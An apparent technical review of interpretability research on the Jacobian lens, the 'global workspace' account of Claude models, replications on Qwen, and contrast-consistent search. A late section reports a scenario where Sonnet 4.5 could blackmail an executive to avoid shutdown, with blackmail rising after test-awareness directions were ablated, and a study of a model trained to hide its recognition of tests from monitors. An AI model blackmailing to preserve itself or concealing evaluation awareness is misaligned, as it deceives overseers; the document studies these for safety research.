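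With 50,304 tokens, even k = 2 gives more than a billion cones, which is too many to try, so Gurnee and colleagues use a greedy method called gradient pursuit. In outline, such a method picks the J-lens vector that best matches the activation, adjusts its coefficient, subtracts the result, and repeats the process on what remains. It readjusts all coefficients as it goes and stops after k vectors. The weighted sum of the chosen vectors is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is its non-J-space component.

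This can give a very different list from sorting tokens by score. If the vectors for *sea* and *ocean* are almost parallel, both get high scores, but once the method has subtracted one, little remains along the direction of the other. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found that a concept's coefficient in the sparse combination had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with its place in the readout, and was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A token can therefore rank near the top of the J-lens without being part of the J-space component.

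Principal angles can't compare two J-spaces, because J-spaces aren't subspaces. Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring each activation's distance from both J-spaces and taking the root mean square of the differences between the two distances. This is a weak kind of closeness, because two J-spaces count as close if they approximate each of the model's activations about equally well. For example, if all activations lie along (1, 1), a horizontal ray and a vertical ray are equally far from each of them, so the measured difference is zero although the rays are perpendicular.

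### The average as a least-squares slope

A derivative reliably predicts only the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies J_ℓ, an average of derivatives, by the whole activation. One explanation for why this works is that the average equals the slope of the best straight-line fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives this equality from Stein's identity.

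Let f(h) be the average final state that follows an activation h, and let p be the probability density of the activations. If p is smooth and positive everywhere, and f doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

For a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, s(h) is −Σ⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this gives

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹

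The right-hand side is the matrix that ordinary least squares would return if we predicted f(h) from h.

Without the Gaussian assumption, the average derivative can differ from the least-squares slope, even in one dimension. Let f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h². If h has a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead always close to either −1 or 1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the least-squares line runs roughly through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so its slope is about 1.

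Yan and colleagues derive the size of this discrepancy in general and estimate it for each layer of Qwen3-8B. They also estimate the error that remains because no linear map can exactly reproduce a nonlinear function. Both errors shrink towards the output, which fits the poor readouts in early layers. This trend is weak evidence for the identity, though, because any linear approximation should improve when fewer blocks remain. Their total also adds a squared prediction error to a squared difference between two matrices, which have different units.

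Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the explanation because activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

Even with Gaussian activations, the average derivative can differ from the least-squares slope, because later states also depend on other positions. Suppose a later state is y = h + z, where z is what attention brings in directly from an earlier word, and h and z are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5. The derivative of y with respect to h is 1, but the least-squares slope is 1.5 because h also helps predict z. Gurnee and colleagues mention this dependence on more than h as one reason the identity is only approximate for their purposes.

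Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless use Stein's identity to extend the J-lens. The J-lens has no vector for a word that spans several tokens, so in a transcript about blackmail its top entries include the fragments *black* and *ext*. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word. They averaged the activations just before it, subtracted the average for all words, and multiplied by the inverse covariance. This "template lens" is the right-hand side of the identity for the probability that the word comes next. It ranked *blackmail* first in that transcript, and for words of one token it recovered hidden steps about as well as the J-lens did.

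So the approximation is useful in practice. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps to the final answer in early layers. We would expect this from a method that can't distinguish what an activation causes from what it merely predicts.

### Size, steadiness and consistency

Ostrow and colleagues describe the average without assuming any distribution. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian in context c from one position to the position τ tokens later, let G_c be its average over the gaps τ, and let v be a direction of length one. They define three quantities:

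a(v) = average of ‖K(c, τ)v‖ over contexts and gaps

ρ_τ(v) = (average of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts) / a(v)

ρ_c(v) = ‖Jv‖ / (average of ‖G_c v‖ over contexts)

The first is the average size of the effect of a unit push along v. The second, lag coherence, drops below 1 when effects at different later positions partly cancel. The third, context coherence, drops below 1 when effects in different contexts partly cancel. Multiplying them gives

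‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The leading singular direction of J is therefore the one with the largest product. If the effects don't change from token to token, the two-dimensional example has the following values.

| Direction and mixture of prompts | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, either mixture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truth, equal mixture | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truth, three to one | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

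The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of matrices, including those from any language model. Ostrow and colleagues also offer a more specific picture, in which contexts share certain directions and a push along them grows or fades at a fixed rate from layer to layer and from token to token. That picture involves assumptions, which they relax to derive the formula.

To see whether real models have directions that score well on all three quantities, they fitted the lens halfway through four open models and measured its singular directions on new text. Each quantity fell steadily from the first direction to the last, and the lens's directions were more coherent than random ones in every model. The product of the three quantities has to fall on the text used for fitting, but the fitting doesn't guarantee that each quantity falls separately or that the pattern holds on new text. The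 results come from one dataset, one layer per model and one range of gaps.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory's predictions about order in a small experiment. They trained two-layer transformers on tokens that sometimes revealed three hidden states, each moving around its own ring. They first gave the states different lifetimes, so that the three persisted from one token to the next with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. A push along a longer-lived state affects more of the later predictions, so a(v) should be larger. As predicted, the lens ranked the states by lifetime in every training run.

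They then had the states advance by 0, 2 or 4 places on a ring of eight. A state that advances four places moves to the opposite side of the ring with each token, so its successive effects cancel. The lens ranked the states in the predicted order in every run at the first layer and in all but one run at the second layer. When they instead made the meaning of a token depend on the token before it, the order was again correct but the results were noisier. In that experiment, the transformer treated even the most context-dependent state more consistently than the theory predicted.

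Both coherences measure cancellation, so an effect can be "steady" or "consistent" without being evenly spread across tokens or contexts. For example, if a push has a strong effect on the next token and none afterwards, ρ_τ is 1 because nothing cancels. Likewise, ρ_c is 1 if the push has an effect in one context out of ten and none in the others.

This helps reconcile the theory with the results of Yan and colleagues, who measured the size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions and found that a small minority of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its neighbours, and others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or collect input from many earlier ones. Keeping only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readout. A J-lens direction can therefore result from strong effects at a few positions, even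 though the lens averages over all of them.

Yan and colleagues also report that the Jacobians shrink with depth, but their sizes are hard to compare across layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* explains why. If we double the stream vector h_ℓ at one layer and rescale the later matrices to compensate, the model computes the same function, but the Jacobian J_ℓ from that layer halves. The product J_ℓ h_ℓ stays the same, and so does the readout.

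How heavily the lens weights a direction is also independent of that direction's variance. If we rescale a single direction instead of the whole stream, as in the earlier discussion of variance, reducing its variance increases its effect per unit push, and the token scores stay the same apart from normalisation. Ostrow and colleagues use a two-dimensional counterexample to prove that a direction the average weights heavily can explain any share of the variance. As they note, this is consistent with the small share, never more than 10%, that Gurnee and colleagues found in the J-space, but it doesn't predict that the share will be small.

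Variance and effect are independent in principle, but they can still be related in trained models. In the four open models, principal components had much larger effects than random directions, and in Qwen3-14B their effects matched those of the lens's directions from the sixth onwards. Their coherence was less ordered.

The theory describes the singular directions of J, whereas the J-space is built from vectors for tokens. If J has singular values σ_i, input directions r_i and output directions q_i, the J-lens vector of a token with unembedding row u is

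Jᵀu = Σ σ_i (q_i · u) r_i

Each J-lens vector is thus a mixture of input directions, weighted by how well their effects survive averaging and how closely those effects match the token's row. A direction whose effect survives averaging well can still contribute little to any J-lens vector if its effect at the output doesn't resemble any token's row.

The formula also suggests how to look for what the lens leaves out. Ostrow and colleagues replaced the plain average over gaps with one whose weights oscillate from token to token. In the small transformers, this revealed the states whose effects rotated at the same rate as the weights oscillated. In a language model, such a lens might pick up syntax, which changes from word to word, but they haven't tested that.

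### Directions that activations rarely follow

A Jacobian covers all d directions, including those along which the model's activations rarely vary. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) treats the activations that occur as points on a surface of much lower dimension than the stream. At each point, some directions run along the surface and the others lead away from it, and the J-lens averages the effects of both.

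They also define a version that keeps only the directions along the surface. If activations are sparse sums of concept directions, this version maps each concept to a weighted average of the outputs when the concept is present, minus the average output when it is absent. In their tests it worked substantially worse than the J-lens, even though it leaves out hypothetical activations. In the middle and later layers, the effects along the surface largely cancelled in the average, and much of the J-lens's performance came from the other directions.

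Nobody knows the true surface in a large language model, so some of the loss may come from estimating it badly. Mackey and colleagues checked their estimates on a 16-dimensional network whose surface was known. Carrying input directions forward through the network gave an accurate estimate, while using neighbouring activations gave a noisy one.

The readout is therefore not fixed by the model's outputs, and two networks that behave identically can have different readouts.

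This conflicts with the least-squares account. In Stein's identity, the average Jacobian depends only on the distribution of the activations and on the final states that follow them, so the model's behaviour away from those activations can't matter. But the identity assumes that the activations have positive density everywhere, so no direction leads away from the data, whereas Mackey and colleagues assume that most directions do. Real activations probably lie between these two cases, with a little variance in nearly every direction. Where that variance is tiny, the data give a regression little information about the slope, so the fitted slope can differ greatly from the derivative.

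The coherence formula is compatible with either view, because it measures the response to a push along a direction whether or not activations ever move that way. A high score on all three quantities therefore doesn't show that the model uses the direction on real text. An intervention that keeps the activation close to those that real text produces would be better evidence than a large derivative.

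### When the simpler lens is enough

Fitting the J-lens takes d backward passes per passage, while the logit lens needs no fitting. The extra computation gains little if layers share nearly the same coordinates. A neuron in the feed-forward network adds its activation times a fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). If the coordinates changed from layer to layer, that vector would mean something different in another layer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

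Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of lenses seems to suggest the opposite. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens vectors were nearly perpendicular to the logit-lens vectors for the same tokens. The average cosine similarity between them rose from near zero to about 0.7 between layers 38 and 58, and approached 1 in the last few layers.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a low cosine doesn't prove that the coordinates have changed. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the early values to J-lens vectors that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. That could happen with fixed coordinates if most effects of an early activation cancel in the average or fade before the output. A neuron's output can also pass a test for keeping roughly the same meaning at a cosine of 0.7, although only about half of the squared length is then shared. Still, the top-ranked token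 usually differed between the two lenses in layers 38 to 58, where the J-lens most often recovered concepts that the logit lens missed.

Attention also writes to the stream, so stable neuron outputs don't rule out changes in the directions that carry information. In the one-layer transformers that Mehendale and Chopra trained to add, attention moved the numbers into directions that overlapped with the original ones only at chance level.

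For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens is a reasonable choice from about layer 62 onwards, where its readouts increasingly match the J-lens's. Between about layers 38 and 58, the J-lens is worth the extra computation. In the first third of the layers, neither lens gives readable results, so odd tokens there are not evidence that the model hasn't yet represented a concept.

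## What the word-linked directions show about how the model is organised

By definition, a J-lens vector is a direction that tends to make a model produce a certain token. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude models also use these directions for more than choosing words. On their account, the models use a small part of the residual stream, the J-space, to report on concepts and reason flexibly with them, while most processing bypasses it. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, again with layers numbered from 0 to 100.

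Many of the experiments swap one concept for another. To replace *spider* with *ant*, the researchers work out how much of each J-lens vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave alone everything perpendicular to both vectors:

c = V⁺h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two vectors. Its pseudoinverse, V⁺, gives the best-fitting amounts c of each vector, and σ swaps the two amounts. An activation with 5 units of *spider* and 1 of *ant* ends up with 1 unit of *spider* and 5 of *ant*.

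### Naming a concept

In the simplest test, the model thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Sonnet 4.5 named soccer, but it named rugby after the vectors for soccer and rugby were swapped.

Comparing the J-space with the rest of the stream requires a representation of a concept that doesn't come from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting concept vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They repeated the naming test with each part, scaled to the same size, and counted how often the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

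| Swapped direction | New concept in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The remainder's low score is partly a result of how the method computes it. The method subtracts the J-lens vectors that best match the concept, so the remainder is nearly perpendicular to them. These presumably include the vector for the concept's own name, which is the average gradient of that name's logit. Adding a small amount of the remainder therefore hardly changes that logit on average. The swaps were large enough for nonlinear effects to matter, so a score of 5% wasn't guaranteed. Still, the method makes the gap between 5% and 59% less surprising.

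In a second test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it detected. They then added the vector for *lightning* throughout the user's message. The model did not name lightning until the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought, which shows that the vectors don't simply make the model output a word regardless of context. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the planted one in most trials.

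### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The definition of the lens explains less of the results on reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the *spider* direction with the *ant* direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

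Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept (*spider*) took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer (*8*), which suggests two separate stages. If the vector for *spider* simply contained some of the direction for *8*, so that swapping the animal also swapped the answer, both swaps should work at the same depth.

They also split the vector for each intermediate concept, again built without the lens, into a J-space part and a remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, although it held only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, so the rest of the stream matters more here than it did for naming. This figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. They conclude that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers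 to rewrite the J-space. But holding those coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place. The drop to 6% could therefore mean that the J-space prevails when the two parts conflict, even if the remainder can also affect the answer directly.

If many parts of the model read the same vector, one swap should work for many questions. Replacing *France* with *China* changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength, and 101 at double strength. The normal-strength swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the 48 for numbers. Swaps failed more often when the original activation contained little of the concept's J-lens vector. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that the vectors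 for number tokens miss.

### The same information in different tasks

Testing the claim that most processing bypasses the J-space requires tasks that use the same information in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and replaced the language's vector with another language's across the tokens of the question. With *Spanish* replaced by *French*, the model identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. *Spanish* appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the task depends on it.

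The second experiment used eleven passages with lines of a fixed width. To continue such a passage with line breaks in the right places, the model must keep track of line length. Number words were almost absent from the readout during this task, and a swap from the forties to the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout, and in one passage the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

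Instructions can also put a concept into the J-space. When the model was told to keep citrus fruits in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, *orange* topped the readout. Much of this is priming, since mentioning the concept had nearly the same effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. In a better-controlled experiment, researchers told the model to imagine that JavaScript code was Python. They also used a probe for real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed. The instruction raised *python* in the readout but hardly moved the probe, while real Python code moved it by several standard deviations.

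The language and line-length experiments are the most direct evidence for the claim, because the tasks in each pair involve the same information and differ only in how the model uses it. But the experiments are small, and the researchers chose tasks where the distinction between flexible and automatic processing seemed clear in advance.

### Removing the ten strongest directions

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten J-lens vectors with the strongest activation at each token, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the unaltered model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just block the answer. They ran fourteen tasks, with unaltered Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

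| Effect of the heaviest ablation on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no change | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a text (SQuAD), sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Well below unaltered Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, trivia questions (TriviaQA), Caesar ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets |
| Depends on the format | School mathematics (GSM8K): much less harm with written working than without |

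In the tasks where the model still did well, it mostly picks an option or copies a phrase. In the others it has to generate an answer, so errors could build up over a longer output. Length is probably not the whole explanation, though, because written mathematical working is longer and held up better. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down replaces storing them in the J-space. On ordinary text, most next-token predictions changed much less than the answers to two-step questions did.

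Trivia questions fit the account poorly. They often require a single remembered fact, and Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will depend on the J-space, and they suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't depend on it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found, so testing the claim requires classifying tasks before running the ablation.

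### Three bands of layers

For every pair of layers, the researchers compared the pairwise similarities among the J-lens vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that needs no shared coordinates. The layers fell into three blocks:

- Before about layer 38, the readout is mostly noise and the J-lens vectors lie close to a small linear subspace.
- From about layer 38 to layer 92, the vectors spread over most of the stream. The readout strongly favours a few tokens, and the top token often stays the same over neighbouring positions.
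- In the last few layers, the readout switches to the token that the model is about to produce.

All these measures come from the lens, so the first band could reflect a failure of the lens rather than a fact about the model. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for a change near layer 38 without using the lens. They blended the embeddings of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___":

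(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They then measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed names. In early layers, it moved gradually from one end to the other as α increased. From around layer 38, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other. With an even blend, the activations for individual sentences ended up close to one country's end or the other's.

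This shows that something in the model changes near layer 38, but not that the J-space causes the change. The activation outside the J-space changed in a similar way, though slightly less sharply.

### How much the J-space holds

The researchers estimated capacity by adding J-lens vectors to their reconstruction of an activation until the next vector improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this took about 25 vectors. Together they explained less than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

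A set of 25 word-linked vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In one experiment, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers counted how many were among the top 25 tokens in the readout. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The readout evidently reflected the category rather than a memory of each word. When the list changed category, the old words disappeared within a few items.

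The model showed no clear interference when holding two unrelated concepts while copying a sentence, but it did when a concept was paired with an arithmetic problem. The correct result then appeared near the top of the readout in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the problem was given alone, and the concept and the result rarely appeared at the same token.

### Amplification and relay

A shared store should also reach many parts of the model. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's feed-forward network (MLP) and measured the length of the output vector. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to roughly ten times as long as random directions did. The output directions of individual neurons produced outputs about as long as random directions did.

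However, random directions are a weak baseline. Ostrow and colleagues found that even principal components have much larger effects. Comparing the J-space with directions that have equally large effects but no link to a word would show whether the amplification is specific to the J-space.

The evidence on attention is stronger. The researchers scored each head in the middle layers on how much it amplifies J-lens vectors and on whether it copies each one without confusing it with the others. The top 1% of heads stood out on both measures. The researchers found no comparably distinct group when they used a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors with the same lengths and angles. They then compared removing the top heads with removing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

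| Measure | Relay heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 readout tokens that remained, in the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that changed | 5% | 2% |
| Planted concepts that the model reported (54% normally) | 9% | no decrease |

Removing the heads had a large effect on reports of planted concepts but only a small effect on ordinary text. The researchers had selected the heads from the weights alone, so these results confirm a prediction about what the heads do.

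### Which results depend on a grader

The swaps, layer bands, capacity estimates and relay measurements need no grader because they use tokens, probabilities or weights, but three other sets of results need one.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at layers 38–54 made the descriptions more mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the texts with three yes-or-no questions about experiential language. Descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way, so the result concerns how the models write about experience in general and can't show whether they have experiences themselves. The quality of short stories, also graded by Opus 4.6, fell only slightly.

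To test a new training method, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. On later tasks without interruptions, the average dishonesty score a grader gave the model fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing a similar set of vectors reversed less of the improvement and also made the original model do worse.

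The paper's text doesn't specify who or what scored the summaries, translations and sonnets in the fourteen-task ablation. The contrast with the spared tasks also rests on two-step questions, which have known answers.

### The global workspace reading, premise by premise

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, holds that specialised processes in the brain run in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar functional role. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and they don't claim that it has the brain's architecture.

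*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three commentaries that Anthropic invited from outside experts. The first is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of global workspace theory. The second is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and also posted his response as *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*.

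Butlin and colleagues define the theory by the first four premises in the table. Dehaene and Naccache emphasise the last two.

| Premise | Evidence in Claude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised modules work in parallel | Some tasks bypass the J-space | Nobody has identified separate modules |
| The store has limited capacity | About 25 vectors, and few unrelated words, at a time | The count covers only concepts with a token |
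| The store broadcasts to every module | One swap can affect several tasks, and some heads relay J-space content | Wide influence isn't the same as reaching every module |
| Current contents affect what enters next | A new category displaces the old one, and arithmetic steps appear in order | Nobody knows what admits a concept |
| Entry is abrupt ("ignition") | Blended inputs switch sharply near layer 38 | Competition for entry is only partly established |
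| Recurrent loops sustain the contents | None within one pass through the model | Later layers and generated tokens are at most a substitute |

### Selection by the lens, and single tokens

Butlin and colleagues separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters the stream and what the stream affects. The strongest is that this stream is a global workspace as described by global workspace theory.

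They doubt that the results establish the second claim, because the lens selects any direction that tends to make a word more likely later on. If the model used one mechanism for concepts in arithmetic and an unrelated one for concepts in stories, and both led to words, the lens would still group the two sets of concepts into one J-space. The selected directions would also have unusually wide effects, because the lens selects for effects. The relay heads are evidence of a shared mechanism, but their scores are averages, so each head may carry only a fragment of the J-space.

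The choice of tokens also distorts the capacity estimate. *Sheepdog* may span several tokens and so have no J-lens vector, and no token distinguishes a dog that bites from a dog that is bitten. The estimate would omit such concepts, but could count *dog*, *Dog* and the French *chien* as three. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which their template lens only partly removes. They also say that a list of tokens can't show how concepts fit together, and that they can't make sense of some readouts.

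Nanda and two collaborators found an example of how much the vocabulary matters. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these tokens appeared in its readout after ambiguous text, including lines of verse and crossword clues. Steering against the tokens' vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, as judged by a language model. Removing the vectors had little effect, so the evidence that they play a causal role is preliminary.

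### Recurrence, and what any multi-step model needs

In the brain, activity loops between regions and can sustain a thought without new input, whereas a transformer sends each token through its layers once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a stack of layers can still reproduce a recurrent network for as many steps as there are layers. For longer reasoning, the model can generate a token and take it as input, although a token carries far less information than an activation.

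Dehaene and Naccache accept that both points reduce the difference, but note that a transformer has no spontaneous activity when it has nothing to process. They also suggest experiments from research on human consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues ran one in which a sentence implied a concept such as France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. With the concept's vector removed at layers 38–54, the model could still name the implied country as well as before, but it failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. Removing the vector of an unrelated concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. In a second test, which is still preliminary, the first word of a sequence determined the last. Removing J-space content harmed the prediction of the last word only when other words came in between.

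Nanda raises the more basic possibility that any model that reasons in several steps has something like a working memory, whether or not it resembles a conscious mind. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in several steps has to store the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only channel between layers. If many later computations might need a concept, it is also efficient to write it along one consistent direction. Nanda considers the evidence for such a memory overwhelming but offers no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

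His argument explains the unspoken steps and the swaps that work across several questions. It doesn't by itself predict that line lengths will enter the J-space only when a question requires them, or that a few heads will specialise in relaying J-space content. These last two results are stronger evidence for the workspace reading than the presence of *spider* in the readout. But a model could have selective access and specialised heads without the modules or the abrupt competition that the theory requires.

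### A replication on an open model

Nanda and his collaborators fitted their own J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages of 128 tokens each. For comparison, they used the logit lens and read or swapped the answer token and the intermediate concept's Chinese token.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swaps when naming an item | Weak but positive effect |
| Layer bands | Present but less clean, with four or five bands |
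| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Multilingual and misspelled prompts | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because related words ranked high |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. That seems fair for the lens as a way of reading activations, but less so for the claim about reasoning, because the control worked better than the intervention on two-step facts. *Paris* may be roughly *France* plus a direction for capital cities, in which case swapping the country partly swaps the answer. The depth difference is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but the Qwen result doesn't rule it out in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and attributes the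 other failures to a weaker model or to mistakes in the experiments.

### Can the lens detect that a model recognises a test?

Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as *fake* and *fictional* appeared in the readout. When they removed the vectors for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out a simpler explanation, which is that removing the vectors may just stop the model from writing those words in its reasoning, and this would then affect what it does next.

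An independent group tested whether the lens can detect when a model recognises something without saying so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it treated a prompt as a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol gave the researchers a label for each answer, and it appeared in answers to 91% of MMLU benchmark questions and in 8% of ordinary chats.

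Donnelly and colleagues fitted the J-lens to the original model and computed 22 scores from words about testing and deployment, averaged over the middle layers. None of the scores predicted the symbol consistently better than chance, and neither did linear probes or a model trained to answer questions about activations. These results don't test the workspace claim directly, because the model's recognition of a test may take place outside the J-space or lack a one-token name, or a lens fitted before the extra training may work poorly on the retrained model. In all three cases, someone monitoring the model couldn't treat the absence of *test* or *fake* from the readout as evidence that it had failed to recognise a test.

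## Concept subspaces from paired prompts and from the model's own vocabulary

The J-lens gives a direction for every token. To find a direction for one concept, such as whether a statement is true, a researcher can write pairs of prompts that differ in that concept and compare the activations. They can also feed the model the concept's name and use the resulting activation as the direction. Neither of these two methods needs labelled examples to produce a direction, but researchers usually still need labels to orient it, choose between candidates or score the result.

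### Contrast-consistent search

The forerunner of the paired-prompt methods is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". One of the two is true, but nobody tells the algorithm which. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", to remove the constant difference between the two words. They then fit a probe p(x) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, by minimising

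[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own calibrated answers scored 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels scored 83.7%. Putting wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower CCS's accuracy on that model.

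The CCS loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of the better orientation, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to avoid this in principle. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) likewise picks the orientation with the higher AUROC, and picks the layer where CCS does best on one benchmark.

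A more serious problem is that the loss isn't specific to truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property g of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, setting p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g gives zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero. The proof doesn't show that CCS will find such a property in practice, since a linear probe may be unable to compute g. What CCS finds depends on which properties are prominent in the activations.

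To make an irrelevant property prominent, Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film-review prompts and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. CCS, PCA on the pair differences and a clustering method all fell to 50% accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative. PCA and clustering separated the two added words instead, and CCS did so perfectly from many of its random starting points. Both texts in a pair contain the same added word, so subtracting one from the other would cancel a direction that encoded only that word. The methods must have picked up a combination of the word and the label at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", the methods predicted Alice's opinion, or perhaps only whether it matched the label.

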